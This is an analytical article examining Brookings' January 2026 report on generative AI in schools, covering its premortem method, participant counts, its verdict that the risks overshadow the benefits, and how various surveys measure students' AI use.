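# The Brookings report of January 2026 on generative AI in schools

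## The report and how the study was made

Brookings' *A new direction for students in an AI world*, published in January 2026, concludes that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently overshadow its benefits. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. OpenAI brought it to the general public in November 2022 with the chatbot ChatGPT, and educators have argued ever since about whether it helps children learn. The report says people can still repair the damage, and its twelve recommendations are about building and using the technology differently.

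The Brookings Institution is a think tank in Washington. Its Center for Universal Education, which works with schools and school systems around the world, carried out the study. Mary Burns, Rebecca Winthrop, Natasha Luther, Emma Venetis and Rida Karim wrote the report. Winthrop directs the Center, and Karim was a student at the University of Virginia when Brookings presented the report on 14 January 2026.

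The five worked with a larger body, the Global Task Force on AI in Education, which the Center launched in September 2024 during the UN General Assembly meetings in New York. On the task force's web page, Brookings describes the members only as education leaders and AI experts from government, multilateral institutions, civil society, teachers' organisations, philanthropy, business, and grassroots networks of students and families. Other sources identify a few members. Mishra (2026), in *An AI Premortem*, a blog post from the day of the report's launch, thanks the lead authors and writes as a member of the task force. According to Learning & the Brain's *Isabelle C. Hau, MBA Profile*, Hau, who runs the Stanford Accelerator for Learning, has advised or served the task force, the investment firm Reach Capital, and the children's app Khan Academy Kids. So at least one contributor had ties to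 the educational technology business. A steering committee commented on a draft in September 2025, but Brookings does not name its members on the task force's page.

Brookings does not name a funder for the study on the report's web page. The page carries standard statements that "a diverse array of funders" supports the institution and that each publication represents only its authors' views. The donor honour roll in Brookings' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the whole institution and does not show who paid for this project. The funding matters more here than for many reports because the report addresses recommendations to technology companies and education funders, and the task force included members from both business and philanthropy.

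### What the authors set out to study

The software comes in many forms, and Burns, Winthrop and colleagues, in their slides on *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, sort it into seven kinds:

- planning and productivity tools for teachers
- adaptive and learning systems that students use themselves
- general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT
- assistive technologies with AI added, for example for students with disabilities
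- administrative systems for schools and other institutions
- specialised tools for one academic subject or field
- companion platforms, where people use a chatbot as a friend, confidant or romantic partner

The report's scope is broad. Generative AI in children's education includes both a lesson planner that only the teacher sees and a chatbot that a fifteen-year-old talks to at midnight, so a one-sentence verdict has to cover both.

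The report covers school-age children under 18 anywhere in the world, and gives equal weight to what they do at home and in class. One member of the steering committee told the authors, "Our students are not regularly accessing AI, but our kids are."

Brookings' *AI 浪潮下的学生发展新方向* (2026), the Chinese edition of the official summary, states the premises that explain why a study of education covers companion chatbots. One is that a child's ability to learn grows out of cognitive, social and emotional development together: a child who can manage emotions pays attention for longer, and relationships with other people give a reason to learn. Another is that schools do much more than teach academic subjects. Children learn there to cooperate and settle disagreements, and parents can go to work because someone is looking after their children. On this view, even reading and mathematics depend on social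 and emotional development, though a reader who thinks of school mainly as the place to learn those subjects may find several of the report's risks irrelevant.

The report's remaining premise is that decades of spending on technology have brought education mixed results at best, and that adopting a tool is not progress in itself. As evidence, it cites a 2024 working paper by Ronak Jain and Samuel Stemper on 2.5 million fifteen-year-olds in 82 countries, which linked the spread of 3G mobile internet between 2000 and 2018 to lower scores in mathematics, reading and science and to a weaker sense of belonging. The comparison is limited because mobile internet is a different technology from a chatbot, but it shows that the researchers did not start out enthusiastic about technology in education.

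The researchers asked three questions: what risks generative AI poses to students, how people can mitigate those risks, and how people can harness the potential benefits. None of the questions was whether the risks or the benefits are currently larger. Their verdict on that comparison, which made the headlines, was a judgement they reached during the study.

### The premortem

The study's questions start with risks because it is a premortem, an exercise in which people imagine that a project has already failed, list the likely causes, and work back to what could prevent them now. Fortune (2026) reported that Brookings rarely uses this format but chose it rather than wait a decade to discuss AI's successes and failures in school.

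The Center had explained that preference at the outset, in Brookings' *The world needs a 'premortem' on generative AI* (2024), using the history of the iPhone. When Apple introduced it in 2007, a cheap pocket computer seemed likely to help students who could not afford a laptop, and some early worries about distraction got little notice. Years later, teachers were struggling to hold the attention of students with phones, and much of the public discussion was about harm. Mishra similarly admits that educators, Mishra included, were so busy working out how to bring social media into classrooms that they gave little thought to what else it might do.

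As Brookings describes the exercise, a team starts with a prompt: "It's (2035). Our innovation, product, or project has failed. Why?" Members brainstorm possible causes, discuss how and why each might come about, and sort them into categories. They then work backwards to the present, decide which risks are most critical, and look for actions that could begin to address them now. For instance, a team might suggest that by 2035 students had stopped writing their own first drafts. It would ask how that happened (perhaps teachers marked only the finished essay), group it with other threats to thinking skills, and propose a measure for now, such as having students draft in class.

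The premortem prompt makes doubts easy to voice, since nobody has to be the one who spoils the plan. It also ensures that the answers will describe failures. A team could run the same exercise on school libraries and produce a substantial list of ways they had failed children. The number of risks a premortem turns up is therefore almost no evidence of how likely any of them is. Readers have to judge that from the other material the researchers gathered, some of which is favourable to AI, such as one teacher's comment that "AI is my favorite colleague."

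The premortem exercises began in December 2024. Interviews, focus groups and consultations ran from January 2025 until September or October (the slides and the web page differ by a month), and the expert panels ran from June to August. The steering committee saw the draft report and recommendations in September, and the authors spent the last three months of the year on the final version. The Center had announced a two-year initiative, but the report came out sixteen months after the task force's launch. Because the interviews ended by October 2025, the teachers and students in the report are describing chatbots from that year or earlier. The authors say in Brookings' Chinese summary that new developments would inevitably make some of their information out of date by publication.

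### Who took part

Burns and colleagues put the total at 505 participants from 50 countries, and break it down like this:

| Activity | Number | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 226 | students, parents and educators |
| Focus groups | 71 | experts |
| Consultations | 232 | stakeholders |
| Delphi panels | 21 | education leaders and AI specialists |

The rows add up to 550, 45 more than the stated total of 505. Neither the slides nor the official summary includes a reason for the difference. The most likely explanation is overlap. An expert who joined a focus group in spring and a Delphi panel in summer would appear in two rows but only once in the total. The summary mentions the Delphi panel separately from the 505, which accounts for some of the gap, but the other three rows still add up to 529. But overlap fits badly with the slide's heading, "505 participations", because a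 count of participations should include the same person twice. The difference doesn't affect the findings, though "about 500" is probably the better figure to quote.

The report lists 117 teachers, 68 students, 41 parents and 72 experts under a chart of the risks that participants named. The first three groups add up to 226, the number of interviewees, so teachers were just over half of the people interviewed and students fewer than a third. If the interviews had been spread evenly across all 50 countries, they would have included fewer than two students from each.

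Fortune quotes a teacher from the study: "Students can't reason. They can't think. They can't solve problems." The teacher watches students work, so this testimony is a good reason to test their reasoning. It does not show how many students are in that state, because the researchers were not drawing a sample from which to estimate it. Nor does it establish that AI is the cause. The teacher cannot see how the same students would have reasoned without a chatbot, and their reasoning might have suffered for other reasons, such as phones and pandemic school closures.

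The same limit applies to interviews and focus groups in general. aiEDU's *K-12 AI Research Atlas* (2026), a catalogue of 360 studies of attitudes to AI and its use in schools, warns that qualitative work explains why people hold a view but "can never tell you how common a view is". It is stricter about structured consultations, which it treats as a record of what an institution proposed after listening, not as a consensus of the people consulted. Consultations were the largest of the Brookings activities. The interviews are most useful for finding what a questionnaire would miss because its designer had not thought to ask. An example is the parent who worried that a son might come to trust an AI platform with his personal doubts more than he would trust a parent.

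### The Delphi panel and the literature

A Delphi panel is a group of experts whom researchers consult in structured rounds to gather and refine their judgements. Usually, each expert answers alone, the organisers circulate a summary of the answers, and the experts then reconsider their own. The procedure is meant to provide the benefits of a discussion without letting the most senior or loudest person decide the outcome.

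The Brookings panel had 21 members. By comparison, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks over three rounds. If one person changes their mind, any percentage moves by almost five points on a panel of 21, compared with less than half a point on a panel of 272. A small panel can still be useful for gathering arguments and priorities if the organisers don't need precise ratings. But experts who agree have often read the same studies, so their agreement adds less to the evidence from those studies than it may seem to.

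The report also draws on more than 400 studies. In principle, these could show what AI causes, which the report's own fieldwork could not, because an experiment can give AI to some students at random and withhold it from others. But according to the summary, rigorous long-term evidence on how AI affects students' learning and well-being is still scarce. That is unsurprising, since no child had used ChatGPT for much more than three years when the report was finished. The report gives this scarcity as one reason for concentrating on the lived experience of children and the adults around them. Brookings' *AI’s future for students is in our hands* presents the result as the start of a conversation and asks readers whether the work is on the right track.

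William Penuel, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, reviewed the report for the National Education Policy Center, a university research centre that commissions outside assessments of think-tank reports. According to the centre's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026), Penuel thought the report's strength was its breadth of perspectives and research. The main complaint about its evidence was that the authors do not systematically weigh it by quality or type, so readers can reach quite different conclusions. This criticism seems fair, and more serious than the small number of students. A randomised trial, an opinion survey and a teacher's remark can all support the claim that AI weakens critical thinking, but to very different degrees. The figure of "over 400 studies" shows how widely the authors read, but how far to believe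 any particular claim depends on which of those studies lies behind it.

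## What "the risks overshadow the benefits" means

Burns and colleagues judge that the risks of AI in children's education overshadow the benefits "at this point in its trajectory". The judgment is about where AI in children's education is heading now, not what the technology must always do. They argue that the risks differ in nature from the benefits because the risks undermine a child's basic development, and so may prevent children from getting the benefits at all.

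The argument has five steps:

1. Generative AI offers six kinds of benefit.
2. It carries six kinds of risk.
3. The risks damage the abilities and relationships that a child needs in order to gain the benefits.
4. The benefits come mostly from narrow use of AI and the risks mostly from wide use.
5. On the present course, most of children's use is wide.

Someone who accepts all five steps should want fewer wide uses of AI in education and more narrow ones, which is roughly what the Brookings report recommends. The steps don't support a ban, since that would remove the narrow uses too.

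### Six benefits and six risks

In their slides, Burns and colleagues list these benefits:

- access to education for children who get little of it
- time for teachers, because AI takes over some planning, marking and paperwork
- better learning outcomes, for example in reading a second language
- personalisation, meaning lessons and practice that suit one student's level
- accessibility for neurodivergent students and students with disabilities
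- assessment that is faster and covers more of what a student can do

Some of these benefits are already real for particular children. GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026) describes a programme for Afghan girls, whom the Taliban bar from school after the primary years. The programme uses AI to digitise the Afghan curriculum, create lessons from it and send them out over WhatsApp in three languages. In *The Risks and Rewards of AI in School*, an Education Week interview by Vilcarino (2026), Winthrop describes students with aphasia, a language disorder, who make synthetic copies of their own voices to talk in class.

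The risks are to:

- cognitive development, when students hand over their thinking and their knowledge, reading, writing and reasoning suffer
- social and emotional development, through loneliness, manipulation or attachment to a chatbot
- trust between students and teachers, and among classmates
- safety, including privacy, sexualised content, surveillance and bias
- autonomy, when students come to depend on AI
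- equity, when rich schools and speakers of major languages get the better tools

Several of the listed benefits are closely related to listed risks. AI narrows a gap when it reaches an Afghan girl, but widens one when companies design for the richest schools. The slides illustrate bias with two requests for feedback on an essay, which differ only in whether the student listens to rap or classical music. The ability to tailor feedback to a student also lets a tool tailor it to a stereotype, so personalisation and bias may come from the same feature.

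### How the risks could cancel the benefits

The official Brookings summary uses trust as its example. If AI weakens trust between students and teachers, students gain less from the AI-enriched materials that those teachers bring to class. In the Center for Humane Technology's *AI Is Breaking Education. Rebecca Winthrop Has the Blueprint to Fix It*, Winthrop says that some teachers use AI to give students comments on a draft that the teachers wouldn't have had time to write themselves, and students take this as a sign that the teacher doesn't care. The extra feedback is a benefit, but a student who resents it may not use it.

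The cognitive version of the argument depends on a difference between adults and children. A professional who asks a chatbot for a first draft has usually written many drafts and can tell a good one from a bad one. A thirteen-year-old is supposed to develop that judgement by writing drafts. The newsletter writer fitzyhistory (2026) explains in *What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools* that the risks threaten the capacity to learn, while the benefits add to learning that already works.

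Winthrop now prefers "cognitive stunting" to the usual term, "cognitive offloading", which means giving a tool mental work that one would otherwise do. At a June webinar (Brookings Institution, *AI and the Future of Teaching and Learning*, 2026), she compared the problem to a child getting too little food to grow, because a child who has never learned to build an argument has nothing to offload. But she also said that nobody knows how many moments of effortful learning a young brain needs, which leaves a large gap in the argument. A student who hands over one essay in ten may lose nothing that matters, and a student who hands over nine probably loses a great deal, but the comparison with food doesn't show where between them the damage begins.

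The claim that the risks differ in kind from the benefits also fits some of the twelve items better than others. Damage to thinking, emotional development, trust or autonomy would plausibly make a child worse at learning. But a data breach can hurt a child badly without affecting their ability to learn, and unequal access to good tools doesn't reduce the abilities of the children who lack them. The risks can cancel some of the benefits but not all of them. A synthetic voice, for example, helps a student with aphasia even if the other students have stopped writing their own essays.

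### Narrow and wide use

Winthrop borrowed the terms from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit concerned with technology's effects on people. Narrow use means AI limited to a set task and combined with vetted content and sound teaching. Wide use means open-ended, unguided use of general chatbots and AI companions, in or out of school. The reasoning is that most good uses in education need very little of what a chatbot can do. For example, a teacher who wants an easier version of a reading passage doesn't need a system that can also write code and give relationship advice.

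The definition of narrow use contains three conditions, and plenty of ordinary cases meet only some of them:

| Case | Set task | Vetted content | Joined to teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inside a digital science textbook | yes | yes | yes |
| General chatbot with a teacher's prompts | while the student keeps to them | no | yes |
| Vetted maths tutor left open at home | yes | yes | only if a teacher follows it up |
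| "Study mode" of a general chatbot | until the student leaves it | no | not usually |
| AI companion | no | no | no |

The study itself includes the case of a chatbot used with a teacher's prompts. One teacher told the researchers that neurodivergent students who struggle with structure get AI to help them plan their work once they have seen which prompts to use. Burns and colleagues list this as a benefit although nobody has vetted what the chatbot will write, so they evidently don't insist on all three conditions. For twenty minutes in class, with the teacher walking round, this is close to narrow use. But the student can type a different request at any time, and at home that evening the same account is a general chatbot.

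A vetted AI maths tutor left open at home has the opposite weakness. It keeps to mathematics and its content is sound, but no adult can see whether the child is solving the problems or clicking through the hints. At the Brookings Institution webinar, Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, described South Korea's digital textbooks, which let students do homework on a phone and send the results to the school's system. A home tutor linked to the school in this way could still count as narrow, because where the child uses it matters less than whether a teacher finds out what happened and acts on it.

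Study modes are versions of general chatbots that coach students instead of giving them the answer. Winthrop, who is critical of them, told the Center for Humane Technology that companies expect students to choose "the broccoli" when the ordinary chatbot, with all the answers, is available in the same place. She thinks developers design for highly motivated students, perhaps because they were such students themselves, while most students look for the quickest way to finish. If she is right, students will switch to the ordinary chatbot whenever homework is due.

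"Narrow" sometimes describes the software too. In an interview with Allison in *We're Raising the First AI Generation. They're Pushing Back*, Winthrop applies the word to technologies, and hopes for small models that developers build for one task and schools run on their own computers. But her favourite example of narrow student use is a maths tutor that runs on Gemini, Google's general model. The use is still narrow if the tutor only lets the student do mathematics.

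If a use counts as narrow only when it comes with sound teaching, then the claim that benefits come from narrow use is partly true by definition, because sound teaching tends to help with or without AI. An advocate could also explain away any bad result by saying the teaching must have been poor. To learn anything about AI from the distinction, researchers have to decide whether a use is narrow before seeing its results.

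Estonia launched a programme called AI Leap in its secondary schools in 2025, with training for teachers and lessons in AI literacy. Students in the last two grades got ITI, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI developed with Estonian education experts to support reasoning rather than simply supply answers. This was narrow AI by Winthrop's own standard, yet in the Brookings Institution's *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach* (2026) she accepts that it had unintended effects. After a year, 73.4% of teachers agreed that students could produce high-quality work without being able to explain the reasoning behind it, and many students said they now turned to AI before a teacher. Teachers benefited more, saving an average of 1.8 hours a week on administration.

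The survey answers come from a single year, and the teachers' statement is about students' work in general. A student with ITI at school could still have used an ordinary chatbot at home. Even so, Estonia is the best test so far of the claim that harm comes mainly from wide use, and the results weaken that claim slightly. Designers can limit what a tool will do, but one that is always available and patient may still draw students away from their teachers.

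### The instructional core test

The Brookings report has a second way of sorting good uses of AI from bad, which depends less on definitions. It is based on the instructional core, the learners, educators and content whose interaction produces learning, with parents around them. AI enriches learning if it raises participation in the core, raises the capabilities of the people in it and supports their interaction. It diminishes learning if it reduces these.

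Suppose a student using an interactive science textbook reads a paragraph on photosynthesis twice, doesn't understand it, and asks the built-in AI to explain it another way. Participation goes up, because without help the student might have stopped reading. Capability also goes up if the explanation is correct, and the student can check it against the vetted paragraph beside it. The student interacts more with the content, but the effect on interaction with the teacher is harder to predict. A student who would once have raised a hand may no longer need to, as in Estonia. But if the textbook showed the teacher which paragraphs had confused the class, the teacher could discuss them with the students the next day.

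A chatbot that writes homework fails on all three. One student told Winthrop about working with the assignment on one half of a laptop screen and ChatGPT on the other, and copying the answers across. That student barely engages with the material, so participation falls, and doesn't practice the skill. When the teacher marks the essay, the comments are about mistakes the student didn't make, so the teacher's effort is wasted too.

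This last kind of damage can reach students who never use a chatbot. Winthrop told Allison about a high school student whose classmates all used AI. Their homework looked fine, so the teacher concluded that the class understood the material and moved on quickly, and the student who had done the work without AI fell further behind. Comparing users with non-users in that class could miss the harm or even make AI look beneficial, because the non-user is one of the people it hurt.

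The test is more useful than the narrow and wide labels because its answers depend on what happens to students, so an evaluation could find that a carefully designed tool fails it. Its weakness is that the three answers can conflict. AI comments on a draft may improve a student's writing but harm the student's relationship with the teacher, and the report gives no rule for that case. It also doesn't specify the period over which to judge a tool, and one that raises participation this term could lower capability by the end of the year.

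### Whether wide use prevails

The verdict also depends on the claim that children don't use AI mostly in narrow ways. At the Brookings Institution webinar, Winthrop gave this as the reason that the risks come out ahead. Schools chose and bought most earlier classroom technology, but generative AI "crashed the party" and turned up on phones, in search results and inside social media, without anyone vetting the content or planning a lesson around it.

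School principals' answers are consistent with this. According to a research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, American principals say that students use AI mainly for homework help and drafting essays, and 88% say that it rarely or never replaces classroom instruction. But "homework help" could mean asking why a minus sign changed or asking for the whole worksheet. Principals also see little of what happens at home, where much of the use takes place. Wide use therefore probably prevails, but the evidence is indirect, and most surveys record whether students use AI without enough detail about how they use it.

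The claim also dates from January 2026, when the report came out. Its warning is about what will happen "[w]ithout proactive and comprehensive intervention", a phrase quoted in AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study, Part IV*, and some intervention has since begun. By September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles had adopted year-long moratoriums on students' use of AI in public schools. Those measures may change how AI is used in classrooms, but they can do little about students using chatbots on their phones at night. Winthrop has become blunter than the report. She told Allison that adults should "shut down wide AI use" for school-age children, though she still wants adults to use narrow AI to help them.

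### A count, a weighing or an order of priority

"Overshadow" is a metaphor, and readers can take it in at least three ways.

The phrase could mean that there are more risks than benefits. The two lists above have six items each, but under those headings the slides list 28 specific risks and 14 specific benefits. Whether the risks outnumber the benefits therefore depends on which level one counts.

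Counting the harms and benefits that participants named could not establish that the risks overshadow the benefits either. A premortem tends to turn up more harms than benefits, and the result also depends on whom the researchers asked. In the chart of risks that participants named, as fitzyhistory reads it, harm to thinking accounted for 65% among students, 46% among parents, 44% among teachers and 18% among experts. Safety accounted for 27% among experts and 3% among parents. A study with more experts and fewer students would have found a different set of worries, even if classrooms were the same. A count also gives every mention equal weight, so a mild complaint about dull essays counts as much as a report of a child in danger.

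The verdict could instead mean that the total harm is greater than the total good. Some of the report's language supports this reading. The Chinese edition from Brookings states that, on the current course, AI clearly does students more harm than good, which is stronger than the "potential risks" in the English brief of March 2026. Showing this would require estimates of how many children gain or lose, by how much and for how long, and some way to compare an hour of a teacher's time with a loss of trust. The report provides neither. It would also require adding up gains and losses that fall on different children, such as the girl in Afghanistan who receives lessons by WhatsApp and the student in Ohio who has stopped writing essays.

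The reason the authors give fits better with an order of priority. Damage to the foundations comes first, however attractive the benefits are, because the benefits depend on those foundations. Fortune also took the verdict to rest on the nature of the risks. The authors address what to attend to first in a passage quoted in Mutantfrog's *AI undermines education and even the Brookings Institution can see it clearly*, where they warn that a focus on good AI-supported teaching could obscure how overuse is undermining "students' very ability to learn".

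This seems the best reading, and it explains how the report could reach a firm conclusion without measuring anything. But almost any activity carries some small chance of harming a child's development, and that alone is no reason to forbid it. The priority holds only if the damage is likely or common enough to matter, and judging that requires some rough weighing. The order of priority can also reverse. A girl whom the government has shut out of secondary school has no classroom relationship for AI to damage, and for her the access AI gives is the foundation. The verdict is much more convincing for children who already have a school and a teacher than for "children's education" everywhere.

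### Penuel's objection and the authors' aim

William Penuel's review for the National Education Policy Center (*NEPC Review*, 2026) complains that the report does not systematically weigh evidence by quality or type. Of the criticisms of the report, this one most weakens its judgment that the risks overshadow the benefits. Penuel has some authority on the point, having directed evaluation research at a centre for learning technology for 13 years.

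Sorting the studies by quality would help show where the argument is weak. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, a review from Stanford, does some of this. Most of the student-facing studies in it look at short interactions with AI, and many measure performance while students still have the tool or soon afterwards. The studies that can show cause and effect are mostly in mathematics and computer science, with much less on social and emotional development or longer-term results. The Brookings verdict therefore depends on a claim about the outcomes researchers have studied least, that AI damages foundations children need later. Sorting the studies would show that much of the support for this claim comes from developmental theory and from what people told the interviewers, though it would not refute the claim.

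Penuel also objects, according to the National Education Policy Center, that the report shows a reluctance to assess decisively whether future benefits can outweigh current risks. Winthrop mixed present and future at the June webinar when she said that the "current and potential future risks" were currently outweighing the benefits, which compares risks from two periods with benefits from only one. She was speaking off the cuff, and the written verdict is more careful. But the report does not settle whether better tools in 2030 would justify accepting some harm now.

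The authors would presumably reply that they meant only to start a conversation. In a line that appears in Piedmont Exedra's *4 takeaways from new report on AI's risks in education*, they say that not even AI's creators can predict its dangers or benefits with complete accuracy. This is a good defence on the question of the future, because whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on what companies, schools and families do next, and a forecast that ignored their choices would be of little use.

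The aim of starting a conversation is a weaker defence against criticism of the report's evidence. A report can start a conversation and still distinguish claims based on experiments from claims based on interviews, and doing so would improve the conversation. The report also urges governments, companies and schools to act on at least one of its recommendations within three years. A school system choosing between paying for a tutor and rewriting its homework policy needs to know which risks are well established.

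## What surveys count as using AI

Judging whether wide use prevails requires knowing how children use AI, but the figures that news outlets most often cite alongside the Brookings verdict show only that most of them do. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reported that 85% of American teachers and 86% of students used AI in the school year 2024–25. It was published for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington non-profit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital life. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because "used AI" means something different in each.

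The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) ran its surveys online between June and August 2025, so respondents were describing a school year that had ended or was about to. It surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12 and 1,018 parents of children in those grades. All the teachers worked in public schools, according to CDT's *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*. CDT used quotas to make each group resemble its national counterpart, and weighted the answers where the match was imperfect. Quotas can match the national share of girls or rural families, but not the share of people who like computers, and people who answer surveys online may well be quicker than others to try a chatbot.

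### Teachers

The survey counted teachers as AI users if they reported at least one item on a list of ways to use AI in class. The most common was developing curriculum and content, which 69% of teachers reported, followed by student engagement (50%), professional development (48%), grading (45%), targeted support for students (44%) and adaptive testing (41%). Between 30% and 40% of teachers reported each of the last three items: administrative work, AI assignments and remote proctoring. The list for special education teachers also included help with the individual plans that students with disabilities receive.

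Some of these don't require generative AI. An adaptive test picks each question based on the student's previous answers, and testing companies were doing that long before ChatGPT. Proctoring software monitors students through a webcam for signs of cheating. A teacher whose class took one adaptive test could therefore count as an AI user without ever opening a chatbot. There are probably few such teachers, since 69% used AI for curriculum and content, presumably mostly with generative tools, and only 16% of teachers are in the total solely because of other items.

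The wording is also loose. For special education plans, and presumably for the rest of the list, CDT asked teachers to indicate "if each was used in your class". A teacher could truthfully say yes because of software the district had bought. Twenty-four percent of teachers said AI had been added automatically to a tool they already had.

The 85% also includes some very light users. Of all teachers, 29% reported seven to ten uses and 40% reported three to six. The other 32% reported two or fewer, and since 15% reported none, about 17% had one or two. That is a fifth of the teachers CDT counts as users. The count also doesn't distinguish a teacher who tried something once from one who did it every day.

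For the same school year, Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* put teachers' use at 60%. A Bowdoin College report on AI in high schools compares this with CDT's figure of 46% for 2023–24 and treats the 14-point difference as growth. Using CDT's 85% as the end point would give a rise of 39 points. Neither calculation is sound. The first mixes two surveys, and the second seems to mix two definitions of use, because the 46% was for generative AI and the 85% is for AI of any kind. Teachers' use has very likely gone up, but these figures can't show by how much.

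### Students

The 86% of students counted as AI users includes anyone who has used AI even once, for school or personal reasons. A sixteen-year-old who once asked ChatGPT for a birthday poem but never used it for homework would be included.

Laird and colleagues also report that 50% of students used AI for school and 73% used it for personal reasons. Since 86% did at least one, 37% did both (50 + 73 − 86). That leaves 13% who used AI only for school and 36% who used it only for personal reasons.

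| Student's use of AI in 2024–25 | Share of all students |
|---|---|
| School and personal | 37% |
| Personal only | 36% |
| School only | 13% |
| None | 14% |

The original figures are rounded, so each of these could be off by about a point. Students with only personal use make up 36 of every 86 users, or about four in ten. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) found that half of high school students used AI for school. Its press release gives the 50% in the same sentence as the 86%, but its newsletter from the same month, *CDT Releases Major New Research on the Use of AI in Schools* (2025), presents the 85% and 86% as signs that AI is "proliferating in classrooms".

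Some questions in the CDT report asked about the student "or a friend". In answer to these, 64% of students reported conversations with AI for tutoring or feedback, and 53% reported getting help with homework when the teacher hadn't allowed it. One heavy user with five friends in the survey could produce six positive answers, so these percentages are a poor measure of how many students do these things, and they don't necessarily contradict the 50%.

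CDT's figures on frequency are more useful, although they cover only back-and-forth conversations with AI. About two-thirds of students had had such a conversation, and 56% of those students had one at least once a week. That is 38% of all students, less than half of the headline figure.

### The College Board's 84%

The College Board, the non-profit that runs the SAT and the Advanced Placement courses, got a much higher figure for schoolwork. In *U.S. High School Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Adair, Howell and colleagues (2025) reported that 84% of high school students used generative AI for schoolwork in May 2025, up from 79% in January. They surveyed about 600 students in each of four months, without telling them who was asking, and did not weight the answers. CDT surveyed students in the same four grades only a few months later and found 50%.

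The answer scale probably explains much of the difference. The College Board asked students how frequently they used generative AI tools for schoolwork, and counted everyone who answered "often", "sometimes" or "rarely", rather than "never", as a user. A follow-up that December, *Variation in High School Student, Parent, and Teacher Attitudes* (Adair, Congiusta and colleagues, 2025), put the share answering "often" or "sometimes" in May at 57%. The other 27%, about a third of the users, used AI rarely. My guess is that students like these tended to leave out their occasional use when CDT asked. If so, the two surveys would nearly agree, since 57% is much closer than 84% to CDT's 50%.

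Students may also have understood the categories differently. "Schoolwork" clearly includes an essay written at home, but a student might take CDT's label, "School/Work", to mean AI used at school, and count homework help on a phone as personal use.

Two other differences should have made the College Board's figure the lower one. It asked only about generative AI, while CDT asked about AI in general, and it asked earlier, when fewer students would have tried it. But its survey listed a broad range of tools as generative, including Grammarly, which corrects writing, and the language app Duolingo. In May, 69% of students had used ChatGPT for assignments, so around 15% of students counted as users only because of some other tool. Adair and colleagues warn in a footnote that question wording, samples and timing could all make their results differ from those of other surveys.

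The rise from 79% to 84% is less certain than it looks. With two random samples of 600, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 4.4 points, only just below the five-point rise, and the lack of weighting adds uncertainty. In the same surveys, boys were ahead of girls in using AI by 15 points in January, 5 in February and less than 1 in March. Habits are unlikely to have changed that fast, so the samples probably varied a good deal from month to month. Frequent use ranged from 52% to 61% over the four surveys and was higher in one of the earlier months than in May.

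Education Week has presented two further College Board figures, 69% for finding information and 54% for answering questions, as regular uses of AI. They come from a separate survey in October 2024, in which about 1,000 students answered the question "When do you think AI is most helpful?" Students could choose several answers, including "When I need information" and "when I have questions that need to be answered." The question did not mention generative AI or schoolwork, and a student who had never used AI could answer it. The figures are easier to confuse because the one for ChatGPT is also 69%.

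The numbers are lower when students report what they used AI for. About half of those who used generative AI for schoolwork used it for activities such as research, brainstorming or editing essays. Since 84% of high school students used it for schoolwork, that is about 42% of all high school students, but the brief's executive summary and the press release, College Board's *New Research* (2025), both say half of all high school students.

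### Later surveys

Several newer surveys have better samples or more detailed questions. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers, whom the polling firm Ipsos reached through a panel of randomly chosen households. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) draws on the American Youth Panel run by RAND, a research institute. The child advocacy group Common Sense Media produced *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which starts at age nine, and *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), which covers only teenagers. *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) describes a survey of 3,000 secondary students by Britebound, a non-profit that helps young people plan for life after school.

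| Survey | Who answered | When | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adair and colleagues (College Board) | grades 9–12 | May 2025 | generative AI for schoolwork, even rarely | 84% |
| Laird and colleagues (CDT) | grades 9–12 | June–Aug 2025 | AI for school | 50% |
| McClain and colleagues (Pew) | ages 13–17 | Sept–Oct 2025 | chatbots for schoolwork, ever | 54% |
| Langreo and Baker (Britebound) | ages 13–18 | Oct–Nov 2025 | AI for school | 67% |
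| Schwartz and Diliberti (RAND) | middle school to college | Dec 2025 | AI for homework | 62% |
| Common Sense Media | ages 9–17 | March 2026 | any AI, for any purpose | 86% |
| Common Sense Media | ages 13–17 | April–May 2026 | AI tools for schoolwork, in class or at home | 70% |

The 86% from March 2026 matches CDT's headline figure only by chance. It covers children as young as nine and counts anyone who has seen the AI summaries above search results as a user. Three-quarters of the children had used or seen these summaries, and two-thirds had used a chatbot.

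Most of the figures for schoolwork alone are between 50% and 70%, with the College Board's well above the rest. Pew's figure is probably the safest for chatbots. Its panel includes households that had no internet access when they joined, and its margin of error is 3.3 points, though only 1.2% of the people originally approached ended up in the survey after refusals at every stage. Pew's figure would leave out a student who uses only Grammarly. A careful summary is that more than half of American teenagers have used AI for schoolwork, with a considerably higher share among older high school students.

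### How often

Teenagers who tried a chatbot once can say they "have used" one. McClain and colleagues asked teenagers how much of their schoolwork they do with a chatbot's help. 10% said all or most of it, 21% said some, 23% said a little, and 45% didn't use chatbots for schoolwork at all. The 10% figure is much more relevant to the worry that students are handing over their thinking than the 54% who use chatbots for any of their schoolwork.

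Common Sense Media asked how often children use AI for schoolwork rather than how much. Among children who use AI, 48% use it for schoolwork at least weekly and 21% do so daily. Among all children aged 9 to 17, the figures are about 41% and 18%. Of the children who use AI, 12% of 9- to 12-year-olds use it for schoolwork every day, compared with 30% of 16- and 17-year-olds.

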